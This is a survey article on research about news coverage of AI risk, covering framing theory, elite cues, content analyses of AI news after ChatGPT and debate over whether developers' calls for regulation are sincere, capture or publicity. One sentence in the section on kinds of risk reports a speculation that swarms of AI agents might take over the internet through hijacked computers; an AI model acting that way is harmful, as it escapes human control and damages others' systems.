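# News coverage of AI risk and the reception of AI developers' calls for regulation

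## Framing, elite cues and requests for regulation: the basic ideas

News coverage of AI risk is reporting and commentary on harm that artificial intelligence does or might do. Much of the research on it starts from 30 November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Some of the gravest warnings in this coverage come from the companies that build the technology. These companies have also made calls for regulation, which are public statements that government should impose binding rules on AI.

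Leaders of three such companies spoke within hours of one another on the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), a column on the news site Axios. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, suggested that Congress require risk assessments and independent audits and let the government block a model's training. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a global pact under which humans would always control AI.

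Most of the ideas researchers use to study how people receive news about AI risk and AI developers' calls for regulation come from the study of American politics and are decades older than ChatGPT.

### Framing and agenda-setting

Framing an issue means selecting and stressing some aspects of it so that they weigh more in how people judge it. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) wrote that communicators can use framing to define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgment and recommend a remedy. A text may do all of these or only one.

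Early coverage of ChatGPT framed the same product in different ways. Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) reported an estimate that the chatbot had reached 100 million monthly users two months after launch, faster than any earlier consumer application. This is a business story about users and speed, and nothing in it calls for a remedy. CBS News' *Here's how many U.S. workers ChatGPT says it could replace* is a jobs story. An outplacement firm had asked the chatbot how many American workers it expected to replace, and the answer was 4.8 million, though a number that a chatbot produces on request is poor evidence about the labour market. Altman framed AI as a threat to humanity when he said "We face existential risk" in 2023, a remark that The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* quoted again in April 2026. Existential risk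 is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. A reader of the Reuters story has no reason to think about government, while a reader of Altman's remark might well wonder why anyone is allowed to sell the product.

A classic experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman retells, showed that presentation alone can change opinion. Subjects imagined a disease that would kill 600 people and chose between two programmes. When the descriptions counted lives saved, 72 percent preferred the programme that would save 200 people for certain over a gamble with the same average result. When the descriptions counted deaths, only 22 percent chose the certain option, in which 400 people would die, although the outcomes were identical. News frames are looser than this, since a journalist who changes the frame usually also changes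 which facts are presented, so a headline about AI is unlikely to shift opinion that much.

A frame also differs from a favourable or hostile opinion. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) describe two frames that recur in AI news: "social progress", in which the technology solves problems and improves life, and "Pandora's box", in which it runs out of control. The first leans in favour of AI and the second against it, but a third frame, public accountability, appeared both in a newspaper article supporting funding of AI for national security and in one supporting a ban on the government's use of facial recognition. In the American coverage they examined from March to October 2020, two years before ChatGPT, social progress already appeared in 55 percent and Pandora's box in 33 percent.

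Agenda-setting is a different effect: the amount of coverage influences which issues people think are important, regardless of how those issues are covered. *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, by McCombs and Shaw, is the founding study. During the 1968 presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which problems concerned them most, and coded the newspapers, magazines and broadcasts that served the town. The media's emphasis on issues and the voters' ranking of them had a nearly perfect correlation of 0.967. McCombs and Shaw said this did not prove the effect, but was what one would expect if it existed. They also cited a line from the political scientist Bernard Cohen that has often been quoted since: the press may often fail to change its readers' opinions, but it is "stunningly successful" at influencing which subjects they think about.

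Agenda-setting and framing have since grown closer. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) explain in *Agenda-Setting Research* that researchers first studied the prominence of issues and later the prominence of particular attributes of an issue, which is close to what others call framing. The distinction is still useful for AI, because heavy coverage of chatbots might make AI a national concern without determining whether people worry about their jobs or about extinction.

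### Elite cues

An elite cue is a signal from a politician, expert, executive or other prominent person that people use as a shortcut to an opinion. The standard account of how cues work is the Receive-Accept-Sample model, which the American political scientist John Zaller set out in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). People receive some of the messages in circulation, accept some of those, and sample from whatever comes to mind when asked for their opinion. Zaller concluded that people rarely hold fixed attitudes on specific issues and instead build an answer on the spot, mostly from the ideas most salient to them at that moment.

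Acceptance is the step that matters for AI. According to a university handout, *John Zaller's RAS Model*, people resist messages that clash with their political leanings "only to the extent that they possess the contextual information necessary" to see the clash. Most partisans have that information about taxes or abortion, but very few have it about whether a regulator should license large AI models, so a confident statement from a prominent person on licensing meets little resistance. Cues are therefore likely to matter most on new and technical questions.

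In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012), Zaller kept the core of his model but wrote that his book had overstated the share of public opinion that leaders can shape. He cited work by Gabriel Lenz, who found that partisans readily adopt their leaders' positions but then give those positions little weight when they choose a candidate. Zaller added that politicians often shape their cues to fit what they expect the public to want, so some of their apparent influence on the public is the public's influence on them. People also use facts when they have them. In two experiments in Bullock's *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011), information about a policy affected attitudes at least as much as cues from party leaders did.

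The model also needs care when applied to AI companies. Zaller mainly had trusted party leaders in mind, whereas the chief executive of an AI company knows the technology far better than the audience does and has a fortune at stake in it, a combination the model was not built for. Audiences also already have ideas about AI, some of them from films, when they hear warnings about runaway machines. When Brewer and colleagues asked a national sample of Americans about AI in their own words, some respondents brought up science fiction, whose stock examples include HAL 9000, the murderous computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Skynet, the defence system that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films.

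### Present harms, misuse and loss of control

Reports of AI risk fall into three main kinds. One is present harms, meaning damage that AI already does or is about to do, such as biased decisions, misinformation, fraud and lost jobs. These make up much of the everyday news. *Four Years Of ChatGPT*, an anniversary piece from the Indian news site Sakshi Post, covers cloned voices, fake videos and the worries of new graduates. It also cites Stanford University's AI Index, which counted 362 AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before. Such a count rises when there is more harm, but also when more people report it.

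Misuse means that people deliberately use a capable AI system to cause harm, and public warnings about it focus mostly on cyberattacks and biological weapons. Loss of control means that AI systems act in ways their makers can no longer stop or correct. For example, Amodei speculated in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might soon be able to take over the internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers. Existential risk falls mostly under loss of control, although a person who used AI to start a pandemic might also threaten humanity's survival.

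These categories overlap. Voice-cloning fraud, for example, is both a misuse of AI and a present harm, so two studies of the same newspapers could report quite different shares for misuse, depending on which category the researchers chose for such stories.

Some critics think the families compete for attention. Richard Seymour's Jacobin essay *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) attacks talk of extinction as a fantasy that distracts from the real damage. This agenda-setting claim is testable because it implies that people who read about extinction should come to care less about bias or fraud.

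### Why a request for regulation is ambiguous

Companies usually fight limits on their business. JD Vance, the American vice president, said in September 2026 that he felt "a little bit weird" about AI firms begging for regulation and that it came off as "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. Such requests can understandably arouse suspicion, because a rule may cost a company's rivals more than it costs the company, and because the request itself makes news that presents the product as enormously powerful. Commentators have interpreted these requests in three ways.

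The sincere reading is that the executives believe the danger is real and that no company can slow down alone while its competitors keep going, so they want a law that binds everyone. VandeHei and Allen lean towards this reading and end by suggesting that readers should perhaps believe the companies.

Under the regulatory capture interpretation, the companies want rules or regulators that serve the industry, or its largest firms, rather than the public. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, said that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of Amodei's plan and that the plan does not work for small custom models. Times Leader's *Apply time-tested wisdom to new challenges from AI*, an editorial from the Las Vegas Review-Journal, argued that industry-approved controls would give today's leading firms a near-permanent place at the top. Economists have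 a theory of such behaviour, which can be tested against what AI companies did when legislators proposed specific laws.

AI developers' warnings can be read as publicity that advertises the power of their products. John Thickstun of Cornell University told Hindustan Times (*When AI companies sell models and fear, read between the lines*) that OpenAI explicitly presents its technology as dangerous, while implying that it is powerful, worth large investments and due a privileged regulatory status.

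These readings can all be true of one person at the same time. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, argues that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", and that the doomsday talk is part of the sales pitch "intentional or not". Because Serazio's version of the publicity reading concerns the effect of the words, an argument about motives may not address it at all.

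The blogger Scott Alexander gives the fullest defence of developers' sincerity in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He points out that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company ties, over half put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10 percent or more. He also cites a long debate about the dangers of superintelligence that Amodei joined in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. This is strong evidence that Amodei, at least, is sincere. It does not show that the rules a company proposes are good ones, because a person who honestly fears AI can still draft a law that only rich firms can afford to obey.

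It is also unclear whether warnings about AI work as publicity. Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping* cites an NBC poll from March 2026 in which 57 percent of respondents said the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, and suggests that the executives' own gloom is partly to blame. This is evidence that warnings are poor publicity with the general public, but the poll doesn't cover investors and corporate buyers. AI companies also accuse each other of using fear as publicity. Altman called Anthropic's decision to restrict a powerful cybersecurity tool "fear-based marketing", and OpenAI restricted one of its own tools not long afterwards.

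Psychology offers two opposing predictions about how audiences respond to AI developers' warnings. The first is that people find a speaker more believable when the message goes against the speaker's interest, since self-interest cannot explain it. A related finding, which The Straits Times traces to studies in the 1940s, is that speakers persuade better when they admit the weaknesses of their own case, especially with educated or sceptical listeners. On this view, an executive who calls the company's product dangerous should be unusually convincing. The second prediction is that a distrusted speaker discredits the message. Cues persuade most when they come from trusted sources, according to the Weatherhead Center's *Elite Cues or Social Cues?*, which summarises work by Joshua Kertzer and Thomas Zeitzoff. Kertzer and Zeitzoff argue that people may take cues from others besides political leaders.

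The correct prediction should depend on how listeners interpret the request. Someone who suspects regulatory capture does not think the executive is speaking against their own interest. Listeners may also disbelieve the warning but support the rules, because distrust of AI companies is a good reason to want them regulated. Experiments can distinguish these possibilities by keeping the words the same and changing only the speaker.

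### What each kind of evidence can show

Content analysis is the systematic coding of a defined set of articles, by people or software, to measure themes, tone or sources. It establishes what news organisations printed, but the results depend on the coding rule. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) uses FrameNet, a database that links words to the types of situation they evoke, so "frame" has a narrower meaning there than in Entman's work. The researchers selected the FrameNet frames related to danger and counted how often they occurred. The words that trigger these frames include "risk", "harm" and "safe", so a sentence that praises a chatbot's safety can raise the danger count. Entman warned in 1993 that coders who simply add up positive and negative statements ignore how prominent each one is, and that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influenced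 any reader.

Case records are dated accounts of what people and companies said and did, including testimony, essays, bills and lobbying. They can show that a company asked for regulation in public while fighting a particular bill in private, which counting articles would not reveal. But they do not record motives, and someone has to choose the cases. Writers who already believe that developers are seeking regulatory capture, or that they are sincere, will find examples to support their view.

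Surveys record what people say they think. Repeating the same questions can also track change, and asking enough other questions can show which attitudes go together. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to ask whether trust in AI companies and a sense of risk predict support for slowing AI down. Its results are associations, so they cannot show whether fear makes people want a slowdown or whether something else, such as a general suspicion of big business, causes both. Zaller's point applies especially here, because when people have hardly considered a subject, the wording of a question may strongly influence their answers.

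In a survey experiment, researchers assign respondents at random to different messages, so that differences in their answers can be attributed to the messages. This is the only one of the four methods that directly shows what a message changes. But the setting is artificial, because respondents read one short text that they might have skipped in ordinary life, and they usually answer minutes later, with no rival message in between. Outside the experiment, people encounter Amodei's warning and Sacks's rebuttal together, often in the same article, and the effect of a frame can vary with its source, its tone and the frames competing against it.

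## Did AI news grow more alarmed after ChatGPT? Counts and content analyses

News organisations were slow to cover ChatGPT. In *How the media is covering ChatGPT*, produced for the Columbia Journalism Review, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tracked stories about it in Media Cloud, a database of online news, and in an archive of television broadcasts. Online coverage took off only in January and February 2023, about two months after the launch, when BuzzFeed announced that it would use ChatGPT to create content, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing, and Google presented a rival called Bard. ChatGPT had gained a million users within days of its release, so the timing suggests that corporate announcements drove the surge more than the product did. On television, business channels, led by CNBC, ran stories about chatbots steadily, while cable news channels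 ran fewer. Six months after its launch, ChatGPT was getting about as much coverage as cryptocurrencies got in 2021, when the price of Bitcoin peaked.

AI news had been growing for years before ChatGPT. Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, searched five newspapers, including The New York Times and USA Today, for articles that mentioned artificial intelligence between January 2009 and September 2018. They found 2,485, and the yearly number rose steeply from 2016. In a sample of 399 articles read by coders, business was the main topic of 35.1 percent, science and technology of 23.6 percent, and politics and policy of only 12 percent. Benefits of AI appeared in 52.9 percent and risks in 47.6 percent, so risk was already a normal part of American AI news.

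Ethics came up in 8.1 percent of the articles from 2017 and 26.8 percent of those from 2018, and mentions of threats from AI also peaked in 2018. According to *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), Fast and Horvitz analysed 30 years of New York Times coverage and found growing concern about losing control of AI, together with hope for its use in healthcare. Researchers who compare the months before and after ChatGPT's release may therefore be measuring a trend that began earlier.

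### Danger words in 5,846 articles

The most detailed before-and-after comparison is *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, by Igor Ryazanov, Carl Öhman and Johanna Björklund of Umeå and Uppsala universities in Sweden. They collected articles from the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch, using 18 of the most visited English-language news sites (eight American, five British and five Indian). To study what the general public reads, they chose free sites such as CNN, the BBC and the Daily Mail and left out paywalled newspapers such as The New York Times. After removing duplicates and articles that did not mention AI, they had 5,846 articles, with 49,120 sentences that named AI explicitly. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little over sixfold, although they call the rise tenfold in the abstract.

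A program trained on the FrameNet database finds the words in each sentence that evoke a type of situation, called a frame, and identifies who or what plays each role in it. In "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", the word "warning" evokes the Warning frame, "artists" fills the role of speaker, and the words after it are the topic. The program found 420,155 instances of frames. From the frames that occurred at least 100 times, the researchers picked 19 related to danger, including Warning, Fear, Theft, Weapon and Killing.

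After ChatGPT's launch, the share of articles with at least one danger frame rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent, and danger frames as a share of all frames rose from 1.76 to 2.19 percent. The second change looks much smaller because the program finds more than eight frames in an average sentence, mostly for ordinary activities such as speaking, using or making something. Danger words are therefore a small part of all frames even in a frightening article, while a single one is enough for the article to count in the first measure. In relative terms, the share of frames grew slightly more, by about 24 percent against 19 percent for articles. The share of frames is also the fairer measure, because the average article mentioned AI 11.8 times after the launch, up from 8.8 before it, and an article that mentions AI more often has more chances to include a danger word.

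Nearly all of the net increase in danger words came from three frames: Warning, whose share tripled, Risky situation, which grew by 87 percent, and Being at risk, which grew by 39 percent. The verb "to warn" and its derivatives trigger nearly all the Warning frames, so much of the increase consisted of reports that somebody had issued a warning. Most kinds of danger word did not become significantly more common, and killing, weapons, attacks and catastrophes kept roughly the same share of the language around AI.

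Two of the researchers also checked the program's work by hand. They independently read 400 sentences that contained danger frames, half from before the launch and half from after it, and judged whether AI was the source of the danger. One found that it was in 35 percent of the earlier sentences and 64 percent of the later ones, and the other found 31 and 67.5 percent. This is the study's strongest evidence of alarm. Most sentences with a danger word did not present AI as dangerous before ChatGPT, so the modest rise in danger frames understates how much the meaning of those sentences changed. Much of the increase came from dangers tied to specific applications, such as fraud, and from unspecified threats, whose share roughly doubled. The proportion of articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs a wide range of tasks as well as humans do, stayed at about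 1.9 percent.

Ryazanov and colleagues do not claim that ChatGPT caused the change. Their percentages pool all 18 sites, and the mix of sites shifted. Only about 1 percent of the Fox News articles and 3.5 percent of the MSN articles appeared before the launch, and coverage on the Indian sites grew about tenfold. Some of the new alarm may therefore have come from outlets that had hardly written about AI before.

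### Headlines: an anxiety index and a British sample

In *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024), Pablo Sanguinetti and Bella Palomo set out to measure "AI anxiety", the unease that news conveys when it portrays AI as a kind of alien that is autonomous, opaque and independent of human beings. They argue that positive and negative are the wrong categories, since a headline like "Generative A.I. Is Here. Who Should Control It?" is neither but may still leave a reader uneasy.

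The sample was 1,682 headlines from June 2022 to May 2023, taken from one national and one regional newspaper in each of the United States, Britain, Spain, France and Germany. The index used nine features of each headline. These included whether AI was the grammatical subject, whether it had a verb that normally describes people, whether the headline mentioned a threat such as human obsolescence or a machine uprising, and how many people, places and organisations it named, since concrete names make a story less eerie. Principal component analysis, a statistical technique, combined the features into one score from 0 to 10. The index is a rough measure because the features are only loosely related, with a reliability coefficient of 0.587, where researchers usually look for 0.7 or more.

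The number of headlines rose from 273 before ChatGPT's launch to 1,409 after it. Average anxiety rose by 10.59 percent, but fell by 6.82 percent in national newspapers and rose by 61.41 percent in regional ones. Conventional sentiment analysis of the same headlines showed that the share of negative headlines grew, although positive ones still outnumbered them. Sanguinetti and Palomo suggest that newspapers that had followed AI for longer had the expertise to cover it soberly, while others took it up because it was popular.

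Readers of the regional press as a whole did encounter more anxious headlines after the launch, but the 61 percent increase for the group overstates how much a typical newsroom changed. The increases that Sanguinetti and Palomo give for four of the five regional papers range from 16 to 59 percent. The group's average rose faster because the mix of papers changed. La Voz de Galicia, the Spanish regional paper whose headlines had the lowest anxiety score of all ten newspapers, published 79 of the roughly 100 regional headlines from before the launch but only about a third of the later ones. Its output slightly less than doubled, while that of the Manchester Evening News, which had the highest score, grew 27-fold and that of Münchner Merkur nearly 38-fold.

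A British study found gloomier coverage in the same period. Roe and Perkins (2023), in *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*, gathered 671 headlines about AI from January to May 2023 and sorted them into themes that they developed while reading. The most common theme was "impending danger", at 37 percent, and another 26 percent of headlines were explanatory. Failures or abuses of AI made up 11 percent, and only 13 percent reported something useful that AI could do. The number of headlines grew from 38 in January to 195 in May. Roe and Perkins collected no headlines from before ChatGPT's release, so their study can't show whether danger had become a more common theme.

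Their label is also broad. It covers both "Rise of the bots! AI to put quarter of jobs at risk" and a headline about Elon Musk's warning of "annihilation".

The Guardian appears in both studies. Roe and Perkins put 32 percent of its headlines in the category of impending danger. Sanguinetti and Palomo found that its anxiety score fell by 6.23 percent after the launch, though it still had one of the three highest scores among their ten newspapers. These findings are compatible because a newspaper can publish many alarming headlines but fewer than before, and only a study that includes an earlier period for comparison can detect the decline.

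### Reading whole articles

Headlines are a poor guide to an article's balance because they have room for only one idea, and editors often choose the one most likely to attract clicks. The British study gave each headline a single theme. Chuan and colleagues coded full articles and allowed more than one answer. They found that 24.8 percent discussed both risks and benefits, 22.3 percent only risks, 24.1 percent only benefits and 28.8 percent neither. If the coders had had to choose one, they could have put about a quarter of the articles in either category.

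In Singapore, researchers read 336 articles about chatbots, virtual assistants and similar systems, published on three mainstream news sites between 2001 and September 2023. They recorded the first frame to appear in each article's headline and opening paragraph, and its overall tone. Until the end of 2022, the most common frame was the technology's benefits, at 38.1 percent of articles. In 2023, the share framed around risks rose from roughly 9 to 19 percent, and the share framed around regulation and responsibility rose from 2.2 to 12.4 percent. But 4.8 percent of articles had a negative tone in both periods. Most articles before 2023 were positive, while 70.5 percent of those from 2023 were neutral.

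Singapore's coverage thus discussed risk much more often, and its tone became more guarded but no more hostile. Counting danger words would probably have suggested growing alarm, even though counting negative articles would have shown no change. The state regulates Singapore's press closely, and the earlier period, which covers two decades, is a loose baseline for a single year.

A strict coding rule can also make alarm look rarer. In *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Swedish articles from before and after ChatGPT, coders checked whether each article's core argument concerned a risk. Such articles became more common but remained a minority. This test is much stricter than searching for a word like "warn", which an otherwise cheerful article might include once.

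### Counts that reach 2025 and 2026

Most of these studies end in 2023, and AI news has changed a great deal since. One scholarly count, made for financial research, continues to the end of 2025. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, searched 387,051 Wall Street Journal articles for those that used both a term from a list about AI and one of 139 word forms related to risk and uncertainty, such as "threat", "fear" and "crisis". These made up 0.31 percent of the newspaper's articles in 2016 and 7.70 percent in 2025, with a particularly sharp rise after 2022.

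The figure is a share of everything the newspaper printed, so it rises when more articles mention AI, even if their tone is no more worried than before. Financial newspapers also use words for risk routinely, and an article can contain both kinds of term without connecting them. To remove such cases, Shen used software to sort the articles into 18 recurring topics and read the 20 most typical articles in each. Shen then discarded four topics in which no more than three of the 20 articles described actual or potential harm from AI. The 25-fold increase is therefore good evidence that the Journal's readers saw AI and risk mentioned together far more often, but weak evidence of a change in tone.

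*Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis 2026), a report by the communications consultancy CARMA, evaluated the tone of 6,006 articles published between January and June 2026 by 500 prominent outlets in 45 countries and territories. It rated 47 percent of the articles positive, down from 57 percent in 2025, and 28 percent negative, up from 13 percent. Mentions of risk grew more slowly, from 28 to 33 percent of all mentions of either risks or opportunities. The report is a commercial publication that offers advice to public relations staff, so its figures deserve less weight than those of the academic studies. Part of the shift also came from a surge in coverage of military AI when the conflict between the United States and Iran broke out.

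### Hype or alarm?

Many critics of AI journalism say the press hypes the technology, which sounds like the opposite of saying it is alarmist. *AI Hype in Journalism* (Dodds, Mine and colleagues, 2026) traces hype partly to journalism's own norms and partly to the tech elite's promises of a brighter future. Hype matters in practice because expectations can attract investment long before anyone knows whether they will come true, a point that *Disappointment or hype* (Vicsek et al., 2026) takes from the sociology of technology.

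If hype means favourable coverage, the charge that the press hypes AI has some support, because positive items outnumbered negative ones in the European and American headlines, in Singapore and in CARMA's global sample. But apart from the fall in anxiety at the national newspapers, the before-and-after comparisons point towards more emphasis on danger or risk, or less enthusiasm, and CARMA's figures suggest that this continued into 2026. So the claim that the press simply promotes AI was more accurate in 2018 than it is now.

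If hype means exaggerating what AI can do, then alarm is often a form of it, because a story about machines annihilating humanity presents them as at least as powerful as a story about machines curing cancer does. Felix Simon of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Tow Center that coverage of a new technology typically splits into predictions of apocalypse and promises of utopia before it settles down. Paris Martineau, a technology reporter, blamed the "breathless" coverage on shrinking newsrooms and the need for web traffic, which would explain both extremes. This is also why Sanguinetti and Palomo built an index of anxiety instead of counting good and bad news.

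How alarmed AI news seems also depends on what it is compared with. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, had two language models rate articles from 12 newspapers and news sites, published between January 2022 and September 2024, as negative, neutral or positive. In the four North American newspapers, 33.1 percent of the articles about AI were rated negative, compared with 40.8 percent of a sample of articles from the same papers that were not mainly about AI.

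The comparison has a weakness, however, because the rating instructions printed in the paper are about how the story represents AI, and it is unclear what a model is rating when the article is about something else. Piper and Pearman's comparisons among AI articles are more reliable. They found that North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely than those from China, India and the Middle East to carry a cautionary lesson, and that the gap shrank to 5 points once they allowed for the North American articles' more negative tone.

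João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen dispute the charge of hype. They examined AI coverage from June 2020 to September 2023 in The New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found fascination with systems like ChatGPT but also persistent tension over who would control them, and all three newspapers compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change. They use the term "open-ended technological inevitability" for the recurring idea that AI's impact is unavoidable but nobody knows what course it will take.

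Magalhães does not think this excuses the journalists. He argues that by presenting AI as inevitable they "ended up serving the interests of Big Tech", and that they should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance to the way companies are introducing it. Counting articles cannot prove a judgement about what newspapers ought to print, but he does identify something that measures of tone miss. Roe and Perkins found one headline in the British press that AI will put a quarter of jobs at risk and another that it will let everyone work a four-day week. The two would sit at opposite ends of any scale from alarm to enthusiasm, yet both take it for granted that AI will transform work.

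## Which dangers the news reports, and whose voices it uses

Danger words became more common in AI news after ChatGPT's launch, but counting them doesn't show whether an article is about a cloned voice or human extinction. Several teams have instead sorted the harms reported in the news into categories, and some have also recorded whom the journalists cited.

### Harms in six countries

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, compared English-language coverage in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They searched GDELT, a database that tracks online news around the world, for articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 that contained any of 40 terms, such as "chatbot", "facial recognition" and "predictive policing". The search returned 921,057 links, of which 178,172 remained after they removed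 sites that only aggregate news or distribute press releases. They could download only 31,252 of these because the rest had disappeared or were behind paywalls and sign-up pages, so the sample leans towards news that anyone can read for free.

OpenAI's GPT-4o then picked out the articles that described some effect of an AI system, summarized each negative effect in one sentence, and assigned each summary to one of seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier classifications of AI risk. It identified 36,793 harms in 12,385 articles. The researchers checked samples by hand and judged the summaries sound for 48 of 50 articles. In a test on 300 harms they had labelled themselves, the model's categories scored 0.90, where 1 means perfect agreement.

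About 40 percent of the downloaded articles reported at least one harm. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* (2024), an earlier paper by the same team, found harms reported in 19.1 percent of 91,930 articles. The samples differ, and the procedures may too, so neither figure is a firm estimate of how much AI news concerns harm. Comparisons among the articles that do report a harm are more useful.

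Four of the seven categories account for most of the reported harms. Socioeconomic and environmental harm covers lost jobs, devalued creative work, power concentrated in a few firms, weak governance and AI's energy use. Misuse covers disinformation campaigns, surveillance, fraud, cyberattacks and weapons. Discrimination includes exposure to toxic content, and misinformation means false content that AI systems produce without anyone intending it. The table gives, for each country, the percentage of harm-reporting articles that mentioned each category. An article can count in several columns.

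| Country | Articles reporting a harm | Socioeconomic and environmental | Misuse | Discrimination | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,983 | 37 | 31 | 20 | 20 |
| Britain | 2,114 | 37 | 38 | 21 | 18 |
| India | 1,255 | 29 | 35 | 16 | 16 |
| Australia | 561 | 35 | 39 | 20 | 22 |
| Israel | 266 | 25 | 35 | 26 | 15 |
| South Africa | 206 | 45 | 33 | 24 | 19 |

Socioeconomic harm came first in the United States and South Africa, and misuse came first in the other four countries, though only by about a point in Britain. The two smallest samples, from South Africa and Israel, also have the most unusual figures. The Daily Maverick published 148 of the 206 South African articles, and the Jerusalem Post published 190 of the 266 Israeli ones, so those figures reflect a single newspaper at least as much as a country. Allaham and colleagues suggest that South African coverage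 may reflect the importance of social justice in the region's politics. They add that they lack the local expertise to explain such differences, and counting articles cannot show editors' reasons.

Journalists and scholars also emphasize different dangers. Misinformation was the least common of the seven categories in the academic work behind the MIT repository, but it received more space overall in the news than privacy problems or people's overreliance on AI.

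### The share of existential risk

None of the seven MIT categories covers existential risk alone. The closest is "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which appeared in 20 percent of the American articles. It includes AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes, but also chatbots that make mistakes and systems that nobody can explain, so the figure is a very poor measure of how often the articles discussed extinction.

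*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), an earlier and wider study by the same researchers, does measure it. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos examined 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries and found AI harms mentioned in 16,312 of them. Two of the researchers first labelled 1,060 harms by hand, using a classification drawn from government and company policies. They added categories where none fit, including existential risk, which covers human extinction, loss of control over AI systems, and AI whose aims conflict with human interests.

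Existential risk appeared in roughly 1,180 articles, which is 7.24 percent of those that reported a harm and less than 3 percent of all the AI articles in the sample. Societal risks, mainly economic harm and political manipulation, appeared in 50.6 percent of the harm-reporting articles, and legal and rights-related risks, such as privacy violations and discrimination, in 32.9 percent. Of the six categories the researchers reported, only environmental risks, at 1.86 percent, had a smaller share than existential risk. The share for existential risk was 9.0 percent in Europe and 6.7 percent in North America.

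These percentages are approximate. GPT-4o agreed with the human labels much less often than in the six-country study, with an average score of 0.60. The researchers reported only the six of 12 categories in which the model found at least 70 percent of the cases that people found. An article that mentions extinction in one sentence also counts as much as one devoted to it.

*Setting the AI Agenda*, the Swedish study, avoids that last problem by coding only core arguments. It covers 74 opinion pieces about AI from leading newspapers, published up to October 2023. Long-term risk, which included hypothetical scenarios as well as existential threats, was central to 11 of them, or 15 percent. Another 31 were about nearer dangers such as biased facial recognition, and 32 did not make risk central. The paper describes pieces about risk as a minority, but by its own counts they are 42 of the 74. The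 share focused on long-term risk is several times higher than in the global sample, perhaps because opinion writers have more freedom than reporters to argue about the distant future.

Before ChatGPT, the subject was even rarer in the American press. Vicsek et al. found the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence in only a few of 208 articles that three elite newspapers published in the year to June 2022. Fear of massive job losses appeared in only five.

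Even after ChatGPT's release, articles about jobs, fraud, privacy and bias far outnumbered those that mentioned the end of humanity. The amount of coverage therefore gives little support to critics such as Seymour, who argue that talk of extinction distracts from real damage. A few prominent stories might still have a disproportionate effect, since these counts give a front-page story no more weight than an item few people opened.

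### Left and right in the American press

Before ChatGPT, liberal news outlets such as The New York Times and The Guardian wrote about AI in a more negative tone than conservative ones such as The Wall Street Journal and the Daily Mail. *Liberal media outlets display a higher aversion to artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2023) describes a study by Angela Yi, Shreyans Goenka and Mario Pandelaere that used software to count the positive and negative emotional words in 7,840 American and British articles from May 2019 to May 2021. Concern that AI would magnify racial and gender bias explained the difference, while concerns about jobs and privacy did not. Coverage also became more negative after the death of George Floyd in 2020, which made social bias a national subject in the United States.

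The later American articles in the six-country study seem to show the reverse. Allaham and colleagues grouped the outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1 percent of articles from right-wing outlets and 24.9 percent of those from left-wing ones. Misuse was also more common in right-wing outlets, at 43.1 percent compared with 36.2 percent. Socioeconomic and environmental harm appeared in 25.7 percent of articles from right-wing outlets, compared with 36.7 percent from left-wing outlets and 40.2 percent from centre-right ones.

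Right-wing and left-wing outlets used the same categories for different complaints, which explains most of the puzzle. People on both sides could agree that AI is biased but want opposite remedies. On discrimination, right-wing outlets reported that Google's Gemini had portrayed the American founding fathers as people of colour, and that ChatGPT's training data made it unfair to conservatives. Left-wing outlets reported on mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of colour and on Porscha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when police wrongly arrested her after facial recognition software flagged her as a carjacking suspect. On misuse, right-wing outlets warned of a government that would "make AI woke", while left-wing outlets warned that AI would help far-right conspiracy theorists spread false claims about voter fraud.

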